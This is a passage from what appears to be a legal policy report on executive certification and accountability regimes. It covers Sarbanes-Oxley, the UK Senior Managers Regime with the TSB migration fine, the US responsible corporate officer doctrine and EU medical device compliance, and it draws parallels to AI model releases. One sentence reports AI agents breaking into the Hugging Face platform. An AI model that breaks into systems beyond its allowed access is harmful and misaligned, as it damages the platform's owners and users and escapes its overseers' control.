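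The other holding concerned section 304 of the Act, which makes chief executives and finance chiefs repay certain bonuses and profits from share sales when misconduct leads to a restatement. The court held that the SEC can seek this money even if the misconduct was someone else's. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit Issues SOX Opinion* notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to accept this reading.

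The judges did not decide whether Jensen and Tekulve had certified anything false, and sent the case back for a jury trial. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the majority also declined to decide what an officer must have known or intended to be liable, but cited another appeals court's decision that related rules require no proof of intent or recklessness. A separate opinion would have held officers liable only if they knew the certification was false or were reckless about it.

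This disagreement matters less for paragraphs 2 and 3 than for the others. Those two cover only what the officer knows, so an honest officer who is unaware of a misstatement has usually not certified anything false. But suppose a finance chief certifies that the company has evaluated its controls because a deputy told him so, and the deputy was lying. That statement is false and has no knowledge qualifier. Under the separate opinion, the finance chief would be liable only if he had been reckless. Under a rule with no mental requirement, he would be liable either way.

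### False certification as an additional charge

As is usual, Scrushy and the Basin Water officers all faced fraud claims as well. Reliable figures on how often officers face a certification charge alone are hard to find, but the law gives criminal prosecutors little reason to bring one. To convict under section 906, they must prove that the officer knew the report was false. Someone who knowingly signs a false report to investors has probably also committed securities fraud, which carries up to 25 years in prison under the U.S. Code, five more than even willful false certification. The certification charge gives jurors a simple act to consider, with a date and a signature, but prosecutors could usually have charged the same person without it.

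The SEC has more to gain from a separate claim for false certification. If it cannot prove that an officer intended to deceive, its main fraud claim may fail, but it may still be able to show that the officer certified an evaluation of controls that never took place. In Jensen, the court confirmed that such a claim exists but left open the question of intent, which determines how useful the claim is. AI legislators face a similar choice. If signers are liable only for knowing lies, the certificate mostly duplicates fraud law. Extending liability to claims made without a proper basis could make careless executives liable too.

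### Proposed changes in 2026

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report to investors less often, which would also reduce how often their officers certify. President Trump had called for the change in September 2025. Cohen, Downes and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, explain that a company could replace its three quarterly reports with one six-month report. Counting the annual report, its officers would then certify twice a year instead of four times. The certificates would stay the same, and according to White & Case's *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*, sections 302 and 906 would both apply to the new report.

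The proposal could leave investors relying for longer on figures that no officer has certified. Cohen and colleagues expect many companies that switch to keep announcing their results every quarter, at least at first, but these announcements do not need a certificate or an accountant's review. Companies must now file a certified quarterly report within 40 or 45 days of the quarter's end. Under the proposal, a company could announce its January to March results in the spring and file no certified report covering them until August. The SEC asked the public how less frequent certification would affect investors, and whether errors, fraud or weak controls might go unnoticed for longer. The comment period ended in July, and the change remains a proposal.

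A separate SEC proposal from May 2026 would exempt many more companies from the auditor's attestation of internal controls, which is an outside check on what the officers certify. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* reports the agency's estimate that 26.7 percent of companies would be newly exempt. The share of companies that do not need the attestation would grow from 51.9 percent to 80.7 percent.

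Supporters of lighter rules point to the cost of the attestation, which Weaver counts among public companies' more resource-intensive annual obligations. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. He argues that Congress gave young companies lighter duties as a temporary step towards full public reporting, and that the proposal would make those duties the permanent default for most companies.

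Auditors would still examine the annual accounts of the exempt companies, and officers would still have to tell the auditors about weaknesses in the controls. But if both proposals pass, the chief executive of a mid-sized company could go from certifying its controls four times a year, with an auditor testing them annually, to certifying them twice a year with no outside opinion on whether they work.

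## Responsibility attached to a job: the UK Senior Managers Regime

Regulators can fine a British bank executive over a failure at the bank even if the executive never certified anything to the public. Under the Senior Managers Regime, banks and other financial firms decide in advance which executive is responsible for each part of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those parts, regulators ask whether the responsible executive took reasonable steps to prevent it. An executive who did not know about a problem may have to explain why not, so ignorance is a weaker excuse than it was for Richard Scrushy at his criminal trial.

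### The excuse of ignorance

In 2012 regulators fined Barclays for trying to manipulate LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. British taxpayers had rescued several banks four years earlier, and Parliament responded to the new scandal by setting up an inquiry into bankers' standards. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded that top bankers had dodged accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". An executive could say nobody had told him about the bad loans, or that he was only one member of the committee that approved them. These excuses were hard to rebut because they were often partly true. After HBOS needed a rescue in 2008, the regulator fined only one of its executives, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending.

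The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards proposed assigning each important responsibility to a named person before anything went wrong. The Bank of England's *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* quotes the Commission's reasoning that responsibility "too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". The Bank accepted that executives in a large organisation have to delegate tasks, but said that delegation must not dilute the responsibility of the most senior people. Parliament legislated in 2013, and the regime took effect for banks in March 2016.

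### Approval, statements and maps

A bank generally needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role, such as chief executive or finance chief. The bank checks that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and the regulator then makes its own assessment. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

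A bank has some freedom in how it divides work between its managers' statements of responsibilities, but it must allocate all the "prescribed responsibilities" listed in the PRA's rules to its senior managers. One of these, as a Bank of England news release explains, is the bank's compliance with the rules on outsourcing.

The bank must also keep a management responsibilities map, which shows how the individual jobs fit together across the whole firm. Suppose a bank's customers cannot make payments for a day. An investigator can use the map to find out who ran payments and who ran technology, then read both executives' statements to see which of them was in charge of the system that failed. These documents make it harder for each executive to claim that the job belonged to the other.

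### Reasonable steps and who has to prove them

The reasonable steps test is part of a statutory duty called the duty of responsibility. Under its guidance, the FCA considers what a competent manager in the same role would have done at the time, without hindsight.

Under the 2013 Act, once the regulator had shown that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area, the manager was originally guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Bankers and their lawyers objected strongly to this "presumption of responsibility". In October 2015 the government announced that it would drop the presumption as it extended the regime to the rest of the financial industry, where it thought reversing the burden of proof would be disproportionate for small firms. The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 instead requires the regulator to prove that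 the manager did not take reasonable steps.

The argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the people inside a firm hold the evidence. British law still reverses it for some corporate crimes. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) gives the example of a large organisation, which is guilty if an associate commits fraud for its benefit unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The argument is weaker for individuals, since a manager who has left a bank may no longer have access to the emails that would clear them, while regulators can compel the bank to hand over its records.

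The change matters most when there are few records. If nobody can establish what a manager did about a warning three years ago, the manager would have lost under the 2013 version but should win under the current one. A careful manager still keeps notes, because an investigator who finds no record of action may infer that the manager took none.

Regulators can also rely on their own conduct rules. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires a manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. It overlaps heavily with the statutory duty and is the rule the PRA used in the TSB case.

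### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The Commission also wanted a criminal offence of recklessness in managing a bank. Becker's *Bank supervision gets personal as UK focuses on accountability* called this the most obvious part of the Commission's push for personal liability. Parliament enacted a version in section 36 of the 2013 Act, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

Prosecutors have to prove much more than a lack of reasonable steps. The senior manager must have made or agreed to a decision about how the bank did business, or failed to take steps that could have prevented that decision. They must have known that the decision might cause the bank to fail. Their conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in their position, and carrying out the decision must have caused the bank to fail.

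No one appears to have been prosecuted for the offence so far. It applies only after a bank has failed, and banks usually fail for several reasons at once, so tracing a failure to one decision would be difficult. The offence also requires that the manager was aware of the danger, so managers can still defend themselves by saying they never noticed it.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and wanted to move the bank to a version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB hired Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, to design, build, test and run the new system. Carlos Abarca had been chief executive of the Spanish subsidiary before he joined TSB as chief information officer in October 2015, so he was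 supervising a company he used to run.

There was little doubt that the migration was Abarca's job. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), which sets out the case against him, his statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration, and the responsibilities map made him accountable for implementing it effectively. He shared the prescribed responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager, but the relationship with SABIS was his part of it. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's systems unstable.

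TSB originally planned to switch in November 2017. The work fell behind, and Abarca played a leading part in the decision to postpone. The new schedule then slipped too. TSB had meanwhile moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and these had problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that some of the incidents came from defects that testing had missed, and that recovery had been too slow. The same month, in a report to the board, the chief risk officer raised the concern that TSB still did not understand all the risks in SABIS's service. SABIS was to rely on 85 suppliers, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work.

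On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks before the switch, SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready. The next day it told Abarca that three had confirmed, that it expected no difficulty with the fourth, and that it felt "comfortable" that the few unfinished tests would reveal no cause for concern. The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to consider giving up its fallback option with Lloyds. All but one of the four suppliers had listed unfinished tasks or tests.

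The remaining tests mentioned in SABIS's letter finished on 17 April. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. In an attestation dated the same day, he told the board that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed that it "will have performed" its obligations in time. He added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received a 972-page memorandum recommending the migration, but its papers did not include the letter, which was in an online data room.

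TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April, and going back was practically impossible. The customers' data transferred safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking and the technology in branches failed. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* puts compensation to customers at £32.7 million and the bank's own fines at £48.65 million.

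The PRA found that Abarca had relied too heavily on SABIS's letter, which was partly a statement of good intentions rather than a record of completed work. He had not checked whether SABIS had critically assessed what its suppliers told it, or made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the trouble with the early services. The suppliers' contracts met the outsourcing rules and SABIS belonged to the same banking group, but neither fact excused him. The PRA concluded that his conduct was outside the range of reasonable responses for a chief information officer in his position, though it did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

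Some of the missing steps would have taken little effort. Abarca could have read the suppliers' confirmations, asked for a new letter once the tests were finished and shown it to the board. It is less clear that these steps would have prevented the failure, which came mainly from faults in configuration, capacity and coding. A full reassessment of SABIS would have been more likely to expose those faults. The PRA said his failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but the conduct rule does not require proof that the missing steps would have worked.

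The PRA set the fine at 15 percent of Abarca's annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600. A 30 percent discount for settling early reduced it to £81,620, or about five and a half weeks' income. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

Abarca's attestation resembles a sub-certification because the board relied on it in deciding to go ahead. Under a law like section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley, a prosecutor would have had to show that Abarca knew the attestation was false, and he may well have believed it. The PRA only had to assess whether he had checked enough to justify his confidence.

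### How often regulators have acted

In 2023, when the regime was seven years old, the law firm Stephenson Harwood described the Abarca case as the *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"*. The fine on the bank chief executive Mr Hunter came later.

No dependable total of penalties is available, partly because regulators can punish senior managers under several rules. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. In 2024 the FCA fined Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise, £350,000 for failing to tell it about a problem with his personal taxes. Both cases concerned what the executive personally did or failed to report, so they provide little evidence of how regulators would judge the supervision of a large project, the part of the regime most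 relevant to launching an AI model.

The small number of cases could mean that managers are taking more care, or that regulators find it hard to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. Either way, a manager who wants to know how much checking is enough has few decisions to learn from.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. They opened consultations in July 2025, and the regulators published a first set of rule changes in April 2026. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) covers matters such as criminal record checks, updates to statements and maps, and the 12-week rule, which lets a firm cover a senior manager's absence without prior approval.

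Larger changes need an Act of Parliament. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government confirmed that it would let the regulators set the requirements for statements of responsibilities in their own rules. Firms had complained about having to update the statements for temporary cover or a change in reporting lines. Some respondents warned that without statutory requirements, inconsistent governance inside firms could dilute responsibilities.

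The government also intends to remove from statute the Certification Regime, which requires firms to certify every year that certain employees below senior manager level are fit for their jobs. Several respondents said the certificate had become a formality, and critics fear the same will happen to executives' signatures. The risk is perhaps greater for a firm that has to issue thousands of certificates a year than for an executive who signs once before a major release.

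The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which contains the changes, entered the House of Lords on 19 May 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *SMCR+ View*, 2026). It was still before Parliament in early November, when *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (Salem and Borley, 2026) discussed its possible effects.

On 22 October the regulators proposed rules to go with the bill. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports an FCA estimate that the rules would save firms £229.9 million a year. For some senior roles, firms would only have to notify the regulators of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes to bring in the changes in the second half of 2027.

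Managers whom firms appoint by notification would still be bound by the duty of responsibility and the conduct rules. The reforms would therefore reduce checks before appointment while keeping liability afterwards, although a fine years after a failure is a poor substitute for keeping an unsuitable person out of the job. The FCA acknowledges that it may have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could get through.

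### Why AI did not get its own senior manager

The regulators considered adding AI to the list of prescribed responsibilities, which would have required firms to put a named senior manager in charge of it. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) reports that most of the feedback was against the idea. The regulators instead confirmed that whoever is responsible for a business area is also responsible for the AI used in it. If a bank uses AI to decide on personal loans, the senior manager for retail lending must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to oversee it.

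There is a good case for making the head of each business area responsible for the AI used there. The head of lending, for example, decides how far to rely on a lending system and already has to answer for bad loans. If there were a separate head of AI, each could blame the other when the system turned customers away unfairly, and the regime was meant to end that kind of diffusion of responsibility. The approach works less well when ten departments share a faulty model, because each manager sees only part of the problem.

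A frontier AI company's main product is its model, and each release is a specific decision that the company could assign to one executive, much as TSB assigned its migration to Abarca. The British regime does not require AI developers to do this because it covers only financial firms.

### Conviction without knowledge in the United States

American law has a harsher form of liability attached to a job, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which courts developed mainly in food and drug cases. Under this doctrine, an officer can be guilty of a crime that the company's staff committed, even if the officer neither took part in it nor knew about it.

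Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Some of its shipments were mislabelled or below standard strength. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on a verdict for the company. In 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that consumers could not protect themselves, so the law put the burden of preventing such harm on people with a responsible share in the business.

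*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, the government wrote to Park, and a later inspection found that the problem remained. Park said he had asked his staff about the problem, learned that a divisional vice president was taking action, and did not see what more he could usefully have done. But he had received a similar warning about a warehouse in Philadelphia, so he had reason to suspect that his system of delegation was not working. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250.

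An officer can argue in defence that they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation. They have to produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power.

| | UK duty of responsibility | UK bank-failure offence | US responsible corporate officer doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying event | The firm broke a regulatory requirement | The bank failed because of a decision | The company broke a law such as the food and drug act |
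| Knowledge | Not required | Awareness that the decision might cause failure | Not required |
| Fault | No reasonable steps | Conduct far below what could reasonably be expected | Failure to use the power to prevent or correct the violation |
| Sanction | Fine or prohibition | Up to seven years in prison | Usually up to one year in prison for a first food or drug offence |

The American defence of powerlessness is narrower than the British defence of reasonable steps. A manager who took every sensible precaution has a complete defence against the British regulators, but an American prosecutor can still argue that the manager had the authority to stop the violation. American courts have sometimes imposed prison terms on this basis. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company that sold eggs contaminated with salmonella.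 They had pleaded guilty without admitting they knew about the contamination.

The defence would be of little use to an AI executive who approves releases, since anyone who can approve a release can also refuse it. But the doctrine applies only when the company has committed an offence, and much of the harm that AI systems might do isn't covered by one. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Slabe argued that no existing crime squarely fitted the incident, because the law requires a human with a guilty mind. He proposes a new offence for companies that fail to prevent serious harm by their AI systems, with a defence for those that prove they took reasonable precautions. Under his proposal, only the company could be convicted, so legislators who wanted to hold executives liable would have to provide for that separately.

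## The person responsible for compliance at medical device makers

American corporate officers can sometimes defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent a violation. EU law on medical devices, however, makes an expert responsible for compliance at each manufacturer without guaranteeing that the expert can stop a shipment.

Article 15 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires each medical device manufacturer to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance", or responsible person. The rule has applied since May 2021 to products ranging from sticking plasters to heart valves, and a sister regulation creates the same role for diagnostic tests. The European Commission's original 2012 proposal called the holder a "qualified person" and cited medicines law as a precedent, but the resulting role is much weaker than its counterpart in medicines.

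The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023) gives official advice on the role. The group consists of member state representatives and a Commission representative, who chairs it. Its advice is not legally binding, but national inspectors will probably follow it because their own authorities helped write it.

### Who can hold the job

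A responsible person needs one year of experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices if they have a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science, and four years if they do not. A lawyer who has never worked in a laboratory can therefore qualify, but could not become a Qualified Person in medicines. The Medical Device Coordination Group adds that the experience should be recent and substantive, so a year spent filing documents or shadowing a colleague does not count.

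The responsible person must normally be an employee. If a corporate group contains several manufacturers, each needs its own responsible person. A manufacturer outside the EU is expected to have its responsible person outside the EU too, preferably near the factory. Its authorised representative, a company inside the EU that acts for it, also needs a responsible person. The Medical Device Coordination Group does not allow one individual to fill both posts, because the representative is supposed to add a second level of scrutiny.

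Manufacturers with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets may use an outside contractor, provided the contractor is "permanently and continuously at their disposal". The contractor must be able to react in time but need not be on call around the clock. This exception may well cover most of the industry. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), small and medium-sized companies make up about 90 percent of it, and most of those have fewer than 50 staff. A contractor with a dozen clients may know the law better than any employee of a small company could, but is less likely to hear informally that a test went badly.

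### The five tasks

Before a company releases a device, the responsible person must ensure that the company has appropriately checked the device's conformity under its quality system. The Medical Device Coordination Group suggests doing this by audit or sampling. The responsible person might check whether test reports use the current version of a standard, or whether staff updated the documents after a product change. They should also judge whether the documents make sense, since a file can be complete and still describe a device that breaks the rules.

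The second task is to ensure that the company draws up the technical documentation and the EU declaration of conformity and keeps both current. The technical documentation describes the device and the evidence for its safety. In the declaration, the manufacturer states that the device meets EU law. Somebody has to sign the declaration, but the regulation does not require the responsible person to do so. One declaration can cover a model of device for years, unlike a certificate issued for each batch.

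The responsible person must also ensure that the company collects and reviews information on how devices already in use perform, and that it reports serious incidents and safety recalls to the authorities. Unlike a Qualified Person's work on a batch, these duties continue for as long as the device is on the market.

The last task applies to devices in clinical studies. The responsible person must ensure that the manufacturer issues a signed statement that the device meets the safety requirements "apart from the aspects covered by the clinical investigation", and that it has taken every precaution on those aspects. The manufacturer therefore doesn't certify that the device meets the requirements the study is meant to test. Again, someone other than the responsible person may sign the statement.

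A company can divide the tasks among several people. BSI's *Responsible persons* explains that the company must assign every task and define each person's responsibility in writing. An engineer could handle the checks before release while a nurse handles incident reports. They would need to talk to each other, because a run of similar incidents may be the first sign of a fault that the checks missed.

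### What the job does not include

Unlike a Qualified Person, the responsible person does not have to sign each release and has no authority under Article 15 to stop one.

The responsible person also depends on the company for information. The guidance says the manufacturer should give them all the information they need, but it lets the manufacturer decide which processes to involve them in (those "it deems relevant"). It also says that responsible persons who cannot do their job properly should inform the manufacturer, but it does not tell them to inform the regulator.

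A company can give the responsible person more power than the law requires. A template appointment letter from OpenRegulatory, which publishes model documents for device makers, gives the responsible person "the necessary authority" for their tasks. A company could go further and write into its quality system that no device ships without the responsible person's approval. Overruling them would then break the company's own procedures, which an inspector could hold against it. But management can usually remove this veto by rewriting the procedures.

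The rule against disadvantaging responsible persons for doing their job properly covers contractors as well as employees, and the Medical Device Coordination Group gives dismissal as an example of a disadvantage. The protection makes it safer to object, but a manager can still overrule the objection and ship the device without breaking this rule.

### A shipment over the responsible person's objection

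Suppose a German company with 200 employees makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein. The company has updated the pump's software, and its quality system requires a test of the low-battery alarm before release. The test equipment breaks down. The responsible person emails the chief executive that the pumps should not ship until someone has tested the alarm. A hospital is waiting for 400 pumps, so the chief executive ships them anyway. A month later an alarm fails to sound, a pump stops, and a patient is badly hurt.

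Under the regulation, the manufacturer is liable. It must ensure that its devices comply and assumes responsibility for this by drawing up the declaration of conformity. Patients can claim compensation from the manufacturer under product liability law. The regulation leaves penalties to the member states.

The responsible person's position is less clear. Article 15 makes her responsible for "ensuring" that the company appropriately checks its devices before release. She can argue that she did check, and that this is how she discovered a test was missing. But the company released the pumps without that test, which its quality system required, so on a literal reading of the article she failed in her duty.

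The guidance is more favorable to her. Under it, the manufacturer has to demonstrate conformity, and a responsible person who cannot meet their obligations should inform the manufacturer, which she did by email. However, a court would not have to accept this reading.

In Germany, it is a crime to put a medical device on the market when there is reasonable suspicion that it endangers patients, punishable by up to three years in prison in ordinary cases. Companies can face administrative fines, but German criminal law applies only to individuals, so prosecutors would look for the person who made the decision. The chief executive is the obvious suspect, and the email helps prosecutors because it shows that he knew about the missing test when he shipped the pumps.

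The responsible person could have been at risk of prosecution if she had objected less firmly. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction of a lawyer who headed the legal and internal audit departments of Berlin's public street-cleaning company. He knew that the company was overcharging property owners but did not tell the chairman or the supervisory board, and the court held that he had aided fraud by doing nothing. It added that compliance officers will generally have a duty to prevent crimes by company staff. That remark was not needed to decide the case, and a court might not extend it to a responsible person under Article 15. Still, if she had mentioned the missing test only to the sales manager and then dropped the matter, a prosecutor could argue that she should have told someone with the power to stop the shipment.

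She could also have gone to the authorities before the accident. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of product safety law directly to a regulator. After the accident, the company must report the injury, so the regulator will learn about the pumps, but too late to protect the patient. Making sure the company files that report is one of her five tasks.

### The Commission's proposal of December 2025

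On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules, which it blamed for high costs and for manufacturers withdrawing some products. It called the qualification requirements for responsible persons "overly prescriptive".

| Part of Article 15 | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | A relevant degree and one year of experience, or four years of experience | "Requisite expertise", with no further detail |
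| Contractors for small manufacturers | Permanently and continuously at the company's disposal | At the company's disposal |
| Authorised representatives | Same qualifications, and permanent and continuous availability | "Requisite expertise", and still permanent and continuous availability |
| The five tasks | As described above | The same, with one updated cross-reference |
| Splitting the tasks, and protection from disadvantage | As described above | No change |

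The responsible person would keep the same duties and gain no new powers. Small companies could still outsource the role, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes. The change should make the post easier to fill, particularly for companies that have a capable engineer without the formal qualifications, but it also makes it easier to appoint someone inexperienced who is unlikely to object. An inspector could still reject a person who plainly lacks expertise, but could not cite a minimum number of years of experience.

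The proposal would also reduce outside checks. Depending on a device's risk class, its manufacturer may need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses compliance. Under the proposal, notified bodies would examine the documents of fewer medium-risk devices. They would audit manufacturers only every two years unless safety issues justified more frequent visits, and would make unannounced visits only for a specific reason. Compliance would then depend more on checks inside the company, while the law would become vaguer about who is fit to oversee them.

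Reactions have been divided. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the EU's AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members sell such checks, so they have a commercial interest in keeping them. In *MDR-Reform*, the industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed the progress and put the potential savings at €3.3 billion a year.

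The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, found national governments broadly supportive, though several were cautious about the combined effect of the simplifications. The responsible person was not among the points they wanted more work on. Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. As of June, Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027. It must then agree a final text with the governments, and the current Article 15 applies until that text takes effect.

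### Responsibility without authority

Even without a veto, the role has some value. Many device companies are started by an engineer or a surgeon who knows little about EU law, and Article 15 requires them to find someone who does. The responsible person also stays involved after launch. If complaints about an alarm arrive in the third year of sales, that person may remember which tests the company struggled with.

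Regulators also benefit, because the manufacturer must register the responsible person's name and contact details in Eudamed, the EU's device database, and update them within a week of any change. An official with a question about a faulty pump knows whom to call. Officials can also notice frequent turnover, such as a third responsible person in a year, and may want to know why the first two left.

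There are also reasons to withhold a veto. Besides the risk of excessive caution, a small company that relies on a part-time contractor could have to hold shipments until that person is available. Notified bodies already provide an outside check on riskier devices, but they do not inspect every shipment, so they would probably not have noticed the missing alarm test. For most devices in the lowest risk class, the manufacturer declares conformity without a notified body, and the responsible person may be the only specialist who looks at the file.

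The main problem is that the person the law makes responsible does not make the decision. Executives may feel they have dealt with compliance by appointing someone, and may blame that person when something goes wrong. Expertise inside the company is not enough if the people in charge want to break the rules. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from its notified body until regulators stopped the sales in 2010. A French court convicted its head of quality in 2013, along with the founder and three other managers.

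Legislators could fix much of this without giving the responsible person a veto. They could require any executive who overrules an objection to sign a short statement confirming that they have read it and giving their reasons for going ahead. The company could still ship, but the person who made the decision would be on record as responsible for it. Sending a copy to the regulator would strengthen the rule, although some responsible persons might then hesitate to raise minor objections. The same rule could work at an AI company, where a chief executive who released a model against the head of safety's advice would have to sign a statement explaining why.

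## How certification statements are worded and what the signer must know

A chief executive who overrules an objection knows what the problem is. More often, executives who sign certificates have not heard of any problem, and the certificate's wording then determines who bears the risk that one exists.

In 1986 the trade association of American carmakers asked the Environmental Protection Agency to change the form that travels with each shipment of hazardous waste, so that the signer would vouch for it only "to the best of my knowledge and belief". The EPA (1986) refused because whoever signs for a shipment should know what is in it. It did let senior officers who sign permit applications rely on what they learned by asking the responsible staff, since those officers may have no firsthand knowledge of the contents.

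The carmakers had a point, though, because the same form asked the signer to certify the company's efforts to produce less waste. At a company with many plants, someone at headquarters may have planned those efforts, and a loading dock worker who can check the drums probably can't check the plan. If signers can't check the facts themselves, lawmakers can qualify the statement, but they can also narrow the claim or choose someone else to sign.

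### Four formulas

Some certificates have no qualifier. When a company files a notice with the US government committee that reviews foreign investment, its chief executive or a delegate certifies that the filing "fully complies" with the rules, according to the regulation reproduced by FindLaw. Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in the U.S. Code, uses the same words. Other certificates cover only what the signer knows, describe how the signer came to believe the statement, or exclude small errors from it.

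| Wording | Example | What makes it false | State of mind for liability | Must the signer look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fully complies" | Section 906 | Any failure to comply | Knowledge, for the crime | Not expressly, but it is risky not to |
| "based on my knowledge" | Section 302, on accuracy | The signer knows of an important error | Disputed in SEC cases | Only by reviewing the report |
| "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry" | Clean Air Act permits | The signer does not believe it, or made no reasonable inquiry | Knowledge for a crime, usually none for a civil penalty | Yes |
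| "in all material respects" | Sections 302 and 906, on fair presentation | An error large enough to matter | Depends on the rest of the statement | No |

Knowledge qualifiers and materiality qualifiers cover different errors. Suppose a finance chief knows that the accounts overstate a $2 billion profit by $300. He can still certify that they are right "in all material respects", but he cannot certify that, to his knowledge, they contain no errors. If the accounts contain a large error that nobody has told him about, only the knowledge qualifier protects him.

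Courts decide whether an event that may never happen is material to investors by considering both its probability and the size of its effect, so a 2 percent chance of losing a company's only factory could be material. In 1999 the SEC's staff warned companies not to assume that any accounting error below 5 percent was immaterial, because a small error can make a loss look like a profit or hide an illegal payment.

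Without a materiality qualifier, even a clerical slip can make a certificate false. PLI's *SOX Certifications*, a blog post for securities lawyers, reproduces the certificate that the biotechnology company Twist Bioscience attached to a quarterly report in February 2026. The chief executive certifies in the first sentence that she has reviewed the company's annual report, which is the wrong document. The error is unlikely to have cost an investor money, but it suggests that nobody read the certificate closely before the company filed it.

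### What it means to know

A person has actual knowledge of a fact when they are aware of it. Weston Smith, the HealthSouth finance chief who admitted to false certification, knew the accounts were wrong when he signed.

Someone has constructive knowledge of a fact if they did not know it but a reasonable person in their position would have found out. If a laboratory report showing illegal emissions has been in a plant manager's inbox for a month, a court may treat her as knowing about the emissions even if she never opened the report. Lawyers often express this as "should have known", a phrase they also use to describe negligence.

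A reckless person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway. *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, by the law firm Cooley, describes an SEC complaint against a chief executive who allegedly signed a filing and its certificate without reading either. According to the SEC, he did nothing to check them and relied entirely on a director's word. The company had also forged its auditors' reports, but Cooley points out that the SEC could bring the same certification charge in much less extreme cases.

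Wilful blindness is harder to prove. The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) held in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, that the person must believe a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a rival's deep fryer. It chose a version sold overseas, which it knew would not carry US patent markings, and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him the design was a copy. The court held that this was enough evidence of wilful blindness, which the law treats as equivalent to knowledge.

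As Rantanen (2011) explains, the court deliberately made wilful blindness harder to prove than recklessness or negligence. An executive may be wilfully blind if she suspects that test results are bad and tells staff not to send them to her, but not if she simply fails to ask about them.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the words "based on my knowledge" in section 302. When the SEC adopted this wording, it said that it was "not meant to change" corporate officers' existing duties, so an officer who had to investigate a warning before 2002 still had to afterwards. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) argues that section 302 covers negligent officers as well as dishonest ones. The separate opinion in the Jensen case, reproduced by Cetient, took the opposite view, partly because a dictionary defines "false" as "intentionally untrue".

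### What a reasonable inquiry involves

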